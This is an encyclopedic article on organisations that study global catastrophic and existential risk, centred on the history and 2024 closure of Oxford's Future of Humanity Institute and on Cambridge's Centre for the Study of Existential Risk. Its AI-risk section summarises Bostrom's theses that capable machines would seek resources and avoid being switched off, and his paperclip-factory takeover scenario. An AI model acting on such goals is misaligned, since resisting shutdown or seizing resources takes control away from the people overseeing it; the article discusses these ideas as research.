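# Organisations that study global catastrophic and existential risk, and what they do about it

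## What these organisations are and how they came about

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm human well-being across the world, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the impact of a large asteroid. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Since 2000, scientists, philosophers and wealthy donors have founded a few dozen institutes and non-profits to study such events, find ways to make them less likely or less deadly, and get those measures adopted. Some are part of universities and publish papers. Others lobby legislators, and a few have tried to put measures in place themselves, one with a telescope and another with a reserve of reactor fuel.

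It is hard to tell how much difference these organisations make. Measuring an organisation's effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and when a catastrophe doesn't occur, there is little evidence of who prevented it.

### Two definitions and what each leaves out

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) date its beginning to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition covers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, even if billions of people live on in either case. The definition excludes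 a war that kills a billion people but leaves the rest able to rebuild. Bostrom described the wars and epidemics of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because none of them had changed the long-term fate of the species.

Global catastrophic risk has no agreed threshold. One of the definitions that Beard and Torres collect sets it at the death of roughly 10 per cent or more of the world's population (about 800 million people today), or comparable damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of humanity, would fall below that threshold.

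The choice determines which risks an institute studies. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the evidence, concludes that natural threats are extremely unlikely to wipe people out, and that it is unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage plausibly could. Someone who counts only extinction therefore has a reason to leave most asteroid and influenza work to others and concentrate on technologies without a track record. The main one is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. With the 10 per cent threshold, nuclear war and failed harvests become high priorities again.

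Researchers disagree on moral grounds about whether extinction should be treated as a separate category. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of what the public thinks about extinction, describes the view that extinction is bad mainly because everyone alive would die. If that is right, extinction is not much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone, and there is little point in giving it its own category. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher whose work Beard and Torres discuss, argues along these lines for studying lesser catastrophes as well. Bostrom thinks most of the loss would be the future generations who would never exist, so he sees an enormous difference between 99 per cent of people dying and everyone dying.

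### Predecessors, and the foundings since 2000

The oldest of these organisations, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, predates Bostrom's definition by more than half a century. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, started it in Chicago in 1945 and published the first issue four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many of the same people helped to set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists, now the Federation of American Scientists. According to Beard and Bronson's *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023), the two divided the work. The Federation took offices in Washington, close to the officials it hoped to influence, while the Bulletin set out to educate the public, because its founders thought public pressure would keep politicians responsible. That idea led to the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin first printed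 in 1947.

The Foresight Institute, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler co-founded in California in 1986, studied the benefits and dangers of nanotechnology, which barely existed at the time. The dangers included Drexler's "grey goo", a scenario in which self-replicating machines run out of control.

The table lists the main foundings since then.

| Founded | Organisation | Place | Legal form | Risks covered | Main kind of work |
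|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Atlanta, later California | US non-profit | AI | Research, later advocacy |
| 2001 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | Washington, DC | US non-profit | Nuclear, biological | Advocacy, direct implementation |
| 2002 | B612 Foundation | California | US non-profit | Asteroids | Research, advocacy, direct implementation |
| 2002 | Lifeboat Foundation | Nevada | US non-profit | All | Publications, conferences |
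| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | University institute (closed 2024) | All | Research |
| 2011 | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | United States | US non-profit | All | Research, policy advice |
| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge, UK | University centre | AI, biotechnology, climate, war | Research, policy advice |
| 2012 | Global Challenges Foundation | Stockholm | Swedish foundation | Climate, weapons of mass destruction, governance | Reports, surveys, a prize |
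| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | Boston area | US non-profit | AI, biotechnology, nuclear | Grants, advocacy |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley, California | University centre | AI | Research |
| 2017 | Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | United States | US non-profit | Collapse of food supply | Research, planning |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Washington, DC | University centre (Georgetown) | AI and other new technologies | Policy research |
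| 2022 | Center for AI Safety | San Francisco | US non-profit | AI | Research, field-building, advocacy |

Sources disagree about two of these dates. Beard and Torres date the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to 2005, but it began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It moved from Atlanta to California in 2005, which may explain the later date.

*What happened to the Lifeboat Foundation's Bitcoin Endowment Fund?*, an article from the cryptocurrency news site Protos, dates the foundation to 2002. Some lists give 2009, which cannot be right, since the foundation absorbed another organisation, the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, in 2007. The article also reports that the US tax authority revoked the foundation's tax exemption after three years without the required filings. *Lifeboat Foundation*, an entry in Gudsy's online directory of charities, lists it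 as exempt again under a ruling of August 2024. The foundation has thousands of people on its advisory boards, including several Nobel laureates, but very little mitigation work to show.

The Global Challenges Foundation began with about 500 million Swedish kronor from the financier László Szombatfalvy, roughly half his fortune at the time. It surveys public opinion on global risks, and in 2016 it offered $5 million in prizes for new models of global governance. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started with $55 million from the foundation Good Ventures, on the recommendation of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It belongs in the table because of its funding and subject matter, though most of its work reads as ordinary technology policy.

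### Three waves of thought

Beard and Torres sort the field's ideas into three waves. They note that many scholars have moved between the waves, and they do not claim that the waves are rival camps or that each replaced the last.

The earliest approach was transhumanist. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and Bostrom combined it with a form of utilitarianism on which every additional happy life makes the world better. He estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Assuming that it holds 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, he arrived at 10²³ people per century. If future minds run as simulations on planet-sized computers, his estimate rises to 10³⁸.

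Anything that closed off such a future counted as a disaster, and Bostrom named four ways it could happen. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into anything more than human. In a "shriek", a posthuman future realises only a narrow part of what was possible, and in a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value. These writers took one hazard at a time, traced the steps from cause to catastrophe, and looked for a step to block. The future they hoped for required the same technologies they feared, so they mostly wanted to make AI and biotechnology safe rather than stop them. Beard and Torres think this outlook limited the field's reach, since few people share its goals.

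The longtermist wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement that took shape after 2009 and tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per unit of money or effort. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists did not have to share the transhumanist hopes, but they still relied on the large number of people who could live in the future. The astronomer Carl Sagan had calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts another 10 million years. On that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million has an expected gain of 500 million lives. Critics see such results as a reason to distrust the method.

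Effective altruists also ask how neglected and how tractable a problem is, which steered many of them towards AI, where few people then worked, and away from climate change and nuclear security. They also brought money. Beard and Torres credit the movement with supporting the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and with helping to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

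The third wave consists of researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, who think about risk differently. Disaster scholars separate the hazard from the vulnerability and the exposure. When a supervolcano erupts, the eruption is the hazard, the world's dependence on its harvests is the vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight that connects them is the exposure. A fairly small shock can bring down a fragile society, and a researcher who studies only the shock will miss that danger. Kuhlemann adds that the field has preferred "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly and appeal to pride in human ingenuity, to slow and messy ones such as the loss of topsoil or fresh water. Writers in this wave mostly work without a shared ethical theory, and many write about "extinction" or "collapse" without invoking humanity's potential.

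Participants in the field wrote this history. Torres contributed to the third wave, and the chapter describes it noticeably more favourably than the others. It is also a history of an academic field, and some organisations in the table started outside it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative came out of arms control, and the B612 Foundation came out of astronomy and spaceflight.

### Why markets and single states are said to underinvest

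The usual explanation for why such organisations are needed is that protection against a global catastrophe is a public good. If someone deflects an asteroid, everybody benefits, including those who paid nothing, so no firm can make a living by selling the service.

States have a milder version of the same problem. If the United States pays the full cost of a measure that protects everyone equally, about 96 per cent of the people it protects live elsewhere, and every other government has a reason to wait for it to pay. Most of the people who would benefit may not have been born yet, and they can neither vote nor contribute to the cost. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, compare underinvestment in prevention to what they call a commons risk, where many people know that an activity does damage but continue because they have failed to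 coordinate.

Psychology probably adds to the shortfall. In one well-known result, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

The economic argument implies that countries will spend too little, but not that they will spend nothing, because a rich country may well find that its own 4 per cent of the benefit is worth the whole price. NASA, for example, has paid for asteroid surveys for decades. The organisation behind the treaty that bans biological weapons is a clearer example of underspending, with an annual budget of $1.4 million in 2020.

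### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify protective measures by the point at which they would stop a catastrophe. Prevention keeps it from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or blocking recovery for good. For the threat of terrorists releasing an engineered virus, controls on dangerous research are prevention, early detection and quarantine are response, and isolated communities with their own food are resilience.

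For humanity to die out, all three layers have to fail. Suppose that they fail independently of one another, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. Then

*P*(extinction) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

In an invented example covering a single century, prevention has a 10 per cent chance of failing, response then has a 20 per cent chance of failing, and resilience has a 5 per cent chance of failing after that. The chance that all three fail is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any one of the three chances reduces the total to one in two thousand. The absolute size of the change makes no difference, as explained in the entry on defence in depth at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Cutting resilience failure from 5 to 2.5 per cent helps as much as cutting response failure from 20 to 10 per cent.

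This supports Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' advice to spread money over all three layers. If the easy improvements in each layer are made first, spending the whole budget on one layer soon means paying a lot for small gains while cheaper improvements in the other two go unfunded.

The symmetry holds only for extinction, though. With the same figures, the chances of the lesser outcomes come out differently:

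| | A catastrophe occurs | It becomes global | It ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Halve the failure of prevention | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Halve the failure of response | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Halve the failure of resilience | 10% | 2% | 0.05% |

Someone who cares only about the last column can treat the layers as equals, but someone who also wants to avoid 800 million deaths should favour prevention and response. The disagreement over definitions therefore affects how money should be spent. The table slightly understates the value of resilience, because a stock of food that saves the last survivors would also feed many people in a disaster well short of extinction.

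The weak assumption is that the layers fail independently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn of risk factors, such as bad global governance, that would weaken the defences without killing everyone themselves. If a breakdown in international cooperation made each layer 50% more likely to fail, the probability of all three failing would rise by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4.

Measures at one layer can also conflict with each other. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions would best withstand various catastrophes, finds no place that is safe from all of them. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, but it would still depend on trade and cooperation with other countries.

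### Research, advocacy, direct implementation and the law

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme identifies useful policies but doesn't show how to get anyone to carry them out. How an organisation goes about that depends partly on where the risk comes from. A charity with enough money could in principle search for dangerous asteroids itself. But only the people who run a laboratory or a missile command can prevent an accident there, so an organisation has to persuade them to act.

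Research means finding out how large a risk is and what would reduce it. Advocacy means trying to persuade governments, firms or the public to adopt a measure, while direct implementation means that the organisation carries out the measure itself. Many groups also do field-building, which means funding, training and bringing together future researchers. Of these activities, advocacy is the one that charity law restricts.

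In the United States, section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts charities from income tax and lets their donors deduct gifts, on condition that "no substantial part" of what they do is an attempt to influence legislation. The statute gives no figure, and case law offers only limited guidance. In *Seasongood v. Commissioner* (1955), a federal appeals court held that less than 5 per cent of a group's time and effort was not substantial. Most charities can instead choose a test based on spending, under section 501(h). This lets them spend up to 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of their annual charitable expenditure on lobbying, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million.

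A charity that spends $2 million a year may thus spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying. At most a quarter of the allowance can go on "grassroots" lobbying, which urges the public to press legislators. The allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches with a budget of $17 million, so one that spends $50 million may use only 2 per cent of its budget for lobbying. The government taxes any excess at 25 per cent, and a charity that persistently exceeds its limit by more than half loses its tax exemption.

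Much of a think tank's work does not count as lobbying. Non-partisan analysis is exempt if it sets out the facts fully and fairly, even when it reaches a firm conclusion about a bill. Discussions with an agency about its regulations are also exempt. Think tanks may not support election candidates at all. Groups that want to lobby without a limit usually set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), whose donors cannot deduct their gifts.

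Charitable status in England and Wales depends on a body's purpose, and the law sets no percentage limit on political activity. In *McGovern v Attorney General* (1981), the High Court refused charitable status to a trust created by Amnesty International because some of its aims amounted to changing the laws and policies of governments. A body with a charitable purpose, such as education or saving lives, may campaign for a new law as a means to that purpose. The Charity Commission's guidance allows it to devote all its resources to political activity for a time, as long as this does not become its continuing and sole activity and it supports no party. A British group that exists only to get one law passed therefore cannot be a charity in England and Wales, whatever its budget, and has to work as an ordinary company or association without the tax relief. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their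 own regulators.

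## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding, and it ran until 2024. It studied what could end humanity or ruin its prospects, and did much to make these risks, especially those from advanced AI, an academic subject. Apart from running a forecasting service during the COVID-19 pandemic, it took hardly any protective measures itself. It produced ideas and relied on governments, companies and other researchers to act on them.

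The university has said very little about the institute, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked there. The fullest record is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), by Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who joined in January 2006 and stayed until it closed. He warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff for a magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), and wrote about the institute again in a chapter of *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025).

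### From three researchers to forty staff

The first money came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, at the time the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute. Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow, had heard about the plan from a colleague and made his case to the university's fundraisers. According to institute legend, he sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner and won him over, though Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point.

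Martin's money also created a school of research institutes, now the Oxford Martin School, and Bostrom's group was meant to look for long-term problems that the other institutes would miss. It began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, none of whom had to teach. They worked on contracts of two or three years because Oxford can hardly dismiss anyone, and these short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual people. Sandberg estimates that the institute extended only about 30 per cent of the contracts.

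The group stayed small for about a decade. It grew quickly after 2017, when large donations arrived, and had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. Many of the newcomers were young. The Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018, paid promising researchers to spend two years at the institute, and a scholarship scheme supported Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology.

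### How the institute worked on a question

By 2016 the institute had written down its criteria for choosing research questions. A question had to matter a great deal for humanity's future, be studied by too few people, and be one that somebody had at least an idea of how to start answering. Academic fashion was not supposed to influence the choice.

Next, the researchers had to show that the question had answers, since many academics assumed that claims about human extinction were guesswork. A 2019 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall shows how they went about it. They used the fossil record to limit how high the natural risk of extinction could be. The core of the argument fits in one line. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years. Suppose that natural disasters had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping the species out in any given year. The chance of lasting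 this long would then be

(1 − 1/10,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.000000002

or about two in a billion, so the real yearly risk is almost certainly lower. There is an obvious objection, which is that nobody is around to count the years of a species that died out, so every observer will find a record of survival. The institute had studied such observation selection effects for years, and the paper drew on that work. Sandberg thinks the result makes a strong case that human-made risks are larger. That takes further argument, though, because a low limit on natural risk doesn't tell anyone how large the other kind is.

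Some of this work led to practical advice. In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse. For example, ten well-meaning laboratories might each know how to make a dangerous virus, in a case where publishing the method would do more harm than good. If each has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging this and publishing, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With fifty laboratories it is about 92 per cent. Bostrom and his colleagues recommended that each laboratory defer to the group's judgement or, better, that someone build an institution to coordinate the decision.

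When a question looked promising, the institute got people working on it through conferences, edited books and research agendas. It used a 2008 conference and the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, to bring people into the field as a whole.

The institute's last step was to stop working on a topic. It did this with human enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve people's abilities, which was its main subject in its first years. By about 2010 the academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and AI and existential risk looked more urgent, so most of the staff moved on. Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse that raises seedlings until they can survive outside.

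### AI risk, from a conference to a separate institute

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, but its chapter on AI kept growing until he dropped the rest. The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011. Bostrom circulated an early manuscript there, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the new company DeepMind, gave a talk. Two researchers in technical AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, joined the institute in 2011 and 2012.

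*Superintelligence* (2014) bases its case for worry on two claims that Bostrom and Armstrong had set out in earlier papers. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a very capable machine could pursue a goal that people would find pointless. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals give a machine the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, is a machine told to increase the output of a paperclip factory. If it can improve itself, it goes on to turn the Earth, and then parts of space, into facilities for making paperclips, and people are in the way even though the machine isn't hostile to them.

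Bostrom's argument applies to a machine that pursues its own goals. His colleague Eric Drexler doubted that anyone needed to build one, arguing in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of specialised AI services could do most of the useful work without a single agent in charge. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told Ough that he considers the paperclip scenario outdated because AI seems to be developing into many systems rather than one that takes over, though he allows that it may still develop as Bostrom described.

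The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Many AI researchers still doubted that safety was a real science, so members of the institute began to publish at AI conferences. Some of their papers dealt with how to interrupt a learning system safely, or how such a system could learn human values by observing behaviour. The institute also surveyed AI experts about when machines would match people and found little consensus. Sandberg admits that there is good reason to doubt such forecasts.

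A technical solution helps only if developers adopt it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a race between AI teams and found that when the winner takes everything, competitors have a reason to sacrifice safety for speed. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe came to Oxford to found the Governance of AI Program, which studied how governments and companies should handle the technology. He published a research agenda for the field in 2018. A report on malicious uses of AI, which grew out of a workshop at the institute, came out the same year. Jeffrey Ding also published a study of China's AI capabilities that year, in which he disputed several common beliefs about the country's competition with the United States. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share any extreme profits with the rest of humanity.

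Dafoe's programme became the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions, though the subject may also have been ready to stand alone by then. At the time, the institute could not freely hire a replacement team.

### What each source of money changed

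Sandberg's report lists the main sources of money.

| Source | Period | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Starting and running the institute |
| Martin School, technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Effects of future technologies |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Errors in models of insured disasters |
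| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million | Not specified |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million | AI research |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | Reserves and new staff |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3 million | AI, biosecurity, long-term strategy, training |

The first four rows add up to about £4.2 million, or roughly £400,000 a year. Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of the funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, and 20 per cent each to Amlin and private donors. This breakdown leaves out the public research grants, which also shaped the work. The European Union paid for a project on human enhancement from 2006 to 2008, which is partly why the institute spent its early years on the subject.

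Because the institute had so little unrestricted funding, its researchers sometimes wrote papers to satisfy a grant. They produced 40 journal papers and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, but the topics were scattered. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, whom Sandberg quotes, blamed this on the funding shortage and worried that donors would then hold the less relevant work against the institute.

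Amlin funded the institute's research on a risk to the insurance industry. Insurers mostly rely on the same few catastrophe models, so an error in one could hit the whole industry at once, much as shared mistakes had hit the banks in 2007 and 2008. The institute developed a way to score this risk, then handed the subject to another group at Oxford. Sandberg calls the research useful but "not a natural fit". Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two researchers in the Martin School's technology programme, estimated that 47 per cent of jobs might be at risk from automation, and the figure became far better known than most of the institute's work on catastrophes.

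The grantmaker Open Philanthropy removed much of this pressure. Most of its 2017 grant went into reserves, which the Future of Humanity Institute said at the time made it less dependent on large academic grants and let it hire good people when it found them. The 2018 award was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Had the institute spent it over the intended three years, it would have had more than ten times its earlier annual income. The institute used this freedom to build teams on AI governance and biosecurity and to train young researchers. Open Philanthropy later made smaller grants, including $939,263 for doctoral students in February 2020.

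Open Philanthropy firmly committed only £6 million of its big award at the start and made the rest conditional on successful hiring. Once the faculty stopped the institute from hiring, it could not get much of the money. Sandberg says that a large part of the grant went unspent, but he gives no figure.

### The closure

The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Every former employee who spoke to Ough believed that the purpose was to throttle their work. By then they had complained for years about slow procedures. After both the donor and the university had approved one small grant, staff had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached their account. They began to measure paperwork in "Oxfords", each equal to 308 emails.

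Delay mattered more during the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, led a forecasting project in the first wave that advised officials of several governments and, by Sandberg's count, had 10,000 users a day. He wanted to add medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned of a second wave. A donor offered to pay, but the plan involved hiring outside software engineers, and the university found the grant too difficult to accept, so the extension never happened. Some of Kulveit's colleagues think the delay led to deaths, but confirming this would require knowing what the forecasts would have shown and whether governments would have heeded them.

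The chair of the philosophy faculty declined to talk to Ough, so the case against the institute comes mostly from former members. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there as an administrator before helping to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff committed small offences, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email and travelling without risk assessments. After someone bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, the faculty ended up paying the monthly charges. The institute also cared more about ideas that might improve the world, wherever they appeared, than about papers in prestigious journals, which are how a philosophy faculty judges its members.

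Bostrom's management became part of the dispute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the scholars' programme and was lead author on the paper on defence in depth, resigned in August 2021. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Cotton-Barratt shared the letter with colleagues and some allies, and somebody passed it to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but set the institute back by about a year. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen to their 2017 level.

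In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23, because he had learned that the critic Émile Torres had found it. In the email he wrote that he believed black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur in describing how others would hear the claim. He apologised and called the email "disgusting". He also said in the apology that whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability was outside his expertise, which critics took as a refusal to reject the idea. Some of his staff also disapproved of the apology. Oxford suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

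Senior staff had meanwhile looked for a solution. They considered appointing a chief executive, under whom Bostrom would direct only the research, and discussed a move to the Faculty of Physics, but neither plan succeeded. They could also have left the university, as Dafoe's team had done, but they valued the connection with Oxford. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the decision in March 2024 from an IT worker who came to collect his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

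In a short statement to Ough, Oxford said that it regularly considers how best to organise its research, that it had decided after such consideration to close the institute, and that it recognised the group's important contribution. In a statement to the student newspaper Cherwell, it described the decision as difficult and thanked the researchers. Oxford gave no reason in either statement. Bostrom says that officials told him they lacked the capacity to manage the institute and denied that the email had played a part. The university has not contradicted him.

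The institute did not close for lack of money, since donors had promised more than it could spend. Both sides' complaints are probably true. When staff ignored small rules, administrators would have had a reason to enforce every rule, and the extra paperwork would have made staff less willing to cooperate. The stronger claim, that the faculty set out to close the institute, depends on the accounts of people who lost out when it closed. The faculty does not seem to have objected to the subject itself, since the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in a more conventional academic style, was still part of the same faculty when Bostrom's group closed. Sandberg himself lists neglect of university politics among the Future of Humanity Institute's failures.

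### How much influence it had

Sandberg claims in his report that the institute pioneered the systematic study of existential risk, invented concepts that are now commonplace, and influenced policy in Britain and at the United Nations. Some of his claims go too far. He describes a 2021 paper on government measures against COVID-19 as one of the ten most widely referenced in the history of the journal *Science*, but he gives no source, and this is hard to believe if he means citations by other scientists. He is more careful elsewhere, and grants that on many topics outside associates did most of the work of building a field.

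People in power had heard of the institute's ideas. Bostrom briefed a UN committee in 2015, and several of his colleagues presented their work to the British parliament. Ord's book *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, introduced general readers to the threats facing humanity, including AI, climate change and man-made pandemics. He also contributed to the UN's Human Development Report of 2020, and in 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted him in a speech to the UN General Assembly. That year the institute also co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's readiness for extreme risks. A quotation in a speech is weak evidence that any government did something differently, and none of these examples shows a government adopting a measure because the institute had asked for it.

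The institute's influence on AI companies may be greater, but it is harder to attribute. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at the institute and later helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Ough counts this towards the institute's record, but he doesn't show that they would have done different work without their time there.

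He does try to estimate what difference the institute made overall. He thinks other people would still have invented AI governance, but the field would have fewer experts and the world would have been slower to notice the threat. That seems reasonable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had existed since 2000, so there was already an organisation concerned about superintelligence. Bostrom's group raised the concern from Oxford and in academic papers, which probably got the attention of scientists and officials who would have ignored an internet essay.

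The influence may have done harm. *Superintelligence* described the power of advanced AI so vividly that the book may have encouraged people to build it, and Ough gives Altman as a possible example. When Ough asked Bostrom about the institute's legacy, Bostrom said it was too early to tell.

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, is more critical. She told Ough that much of the research was poor and perhaps harmful. She objects to dividing existential risk into separate hazards such as AI and pandemics, because the same institutions and incentives can produce several of them. Factory farming, for example, makes new animal diseases more likely, and a researcher who thinks only about protective masks will not ask why outbreaks keep happening. The institute usually answered that such causes are real but that a small group has little chance of changing them quickly. This disagreement is close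 to the one between the first and third waves of the field, and is partly about how much a few dozen academics can achieve.

### Where its people and topics went

Most of the staff stayed in the field. By 2025 Ord and several former colleagues had regrouped at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and is based in Oxford but has no ties to the university. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new institute in Stockholm. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, Leike went to the AI company Anthropic, and Drexler continued to work on AI governance. Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, a book about how people might live if superintelligence turns out well, and told Ough that he had had enough of academia.

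The institute's research topics have spread further than its alumni, dozens of whom work at AI companies, in think tanks and in government agencies. The Centre for the Governance of AI continues as an independent organisation. The institute had also begun to study whether AI systems could be conscious and deserve moral consideration. A 2023 paper by Patrick Butlin and colleagues, which Sandberg counts among the institute's major late works, proposed checking existing systems against the leading scientific theories of consciousness. Oxford also stayed in the area, announcing a Human-Centered AI Lab for "big-picture thinking" within four months of the closure. The lab is in the Faculty of Philosophy and has an entirely new staff.

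## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and British risk policy

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is a research centre at Cambridge University, founded in November 2012 by the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became one of the field's main donors. It has outlived the Oxford institute and worked more closely with the British Parliament. Since 2018, people connected with the centre have started a parliamentary group, co-written a list of costed proposals for ministers and sat on a House of Lords committee. Britain has rewritten much of its risk planning over the same years, but COVID-19 would have given any government a reason to do so.

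The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists biological, environmental and AI risks as its subjects, along with the general problem of managing extreme technologies. Its researchers have also written about volcanic eruptions and nuclear war. The Cambridge centre has kept a wider range of subjects than the Oxford institute, which moved steadily towards AI.

### A different place in the university

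The centre started with very little money. Tallinn provided seed funding, and two other donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, then paid for a year of workshops, publicity and grant applications. According to an early notice from the centre, one of those applications, to the European Research Council, ranked highly but failed in the final round.

Oxford's institute belonged to a single faculty, and that faculty shrank it just by freezing hiring. The Cambridge centre also began among philosophers, but in 2021 the University of Cambridge told the national research assessment that the centre's researchers had spread across several subject areas. This probably makes the centre less dependent on the goodwill of one department.

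The centre also teaches a master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, which is open to applications for October 2027. Students learn how researchers study unprecedented risks, how policymaking works in practice, and what the University of Cambridge calls "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices". They can continue with a PhD at the centre, which takes three to four years full-time. The Oxford institute trained young researchers through fellowships and scholarships, but it never had a degree course, which gives a university a reason to keep the people who teach it.

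The Cambridge centre has changed directors more often than the Oxford institute, which Nick Bostrom directed for its whole existence. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI and other risks, gave the centre $1 million. In the Future of Life Institute's summary of the grant, *University of Cambridge* (2023), the centre says the money funded a five-year director's post that it could not otherwise have filled. Matthew Connelly, a historian, took the post in July 2023.

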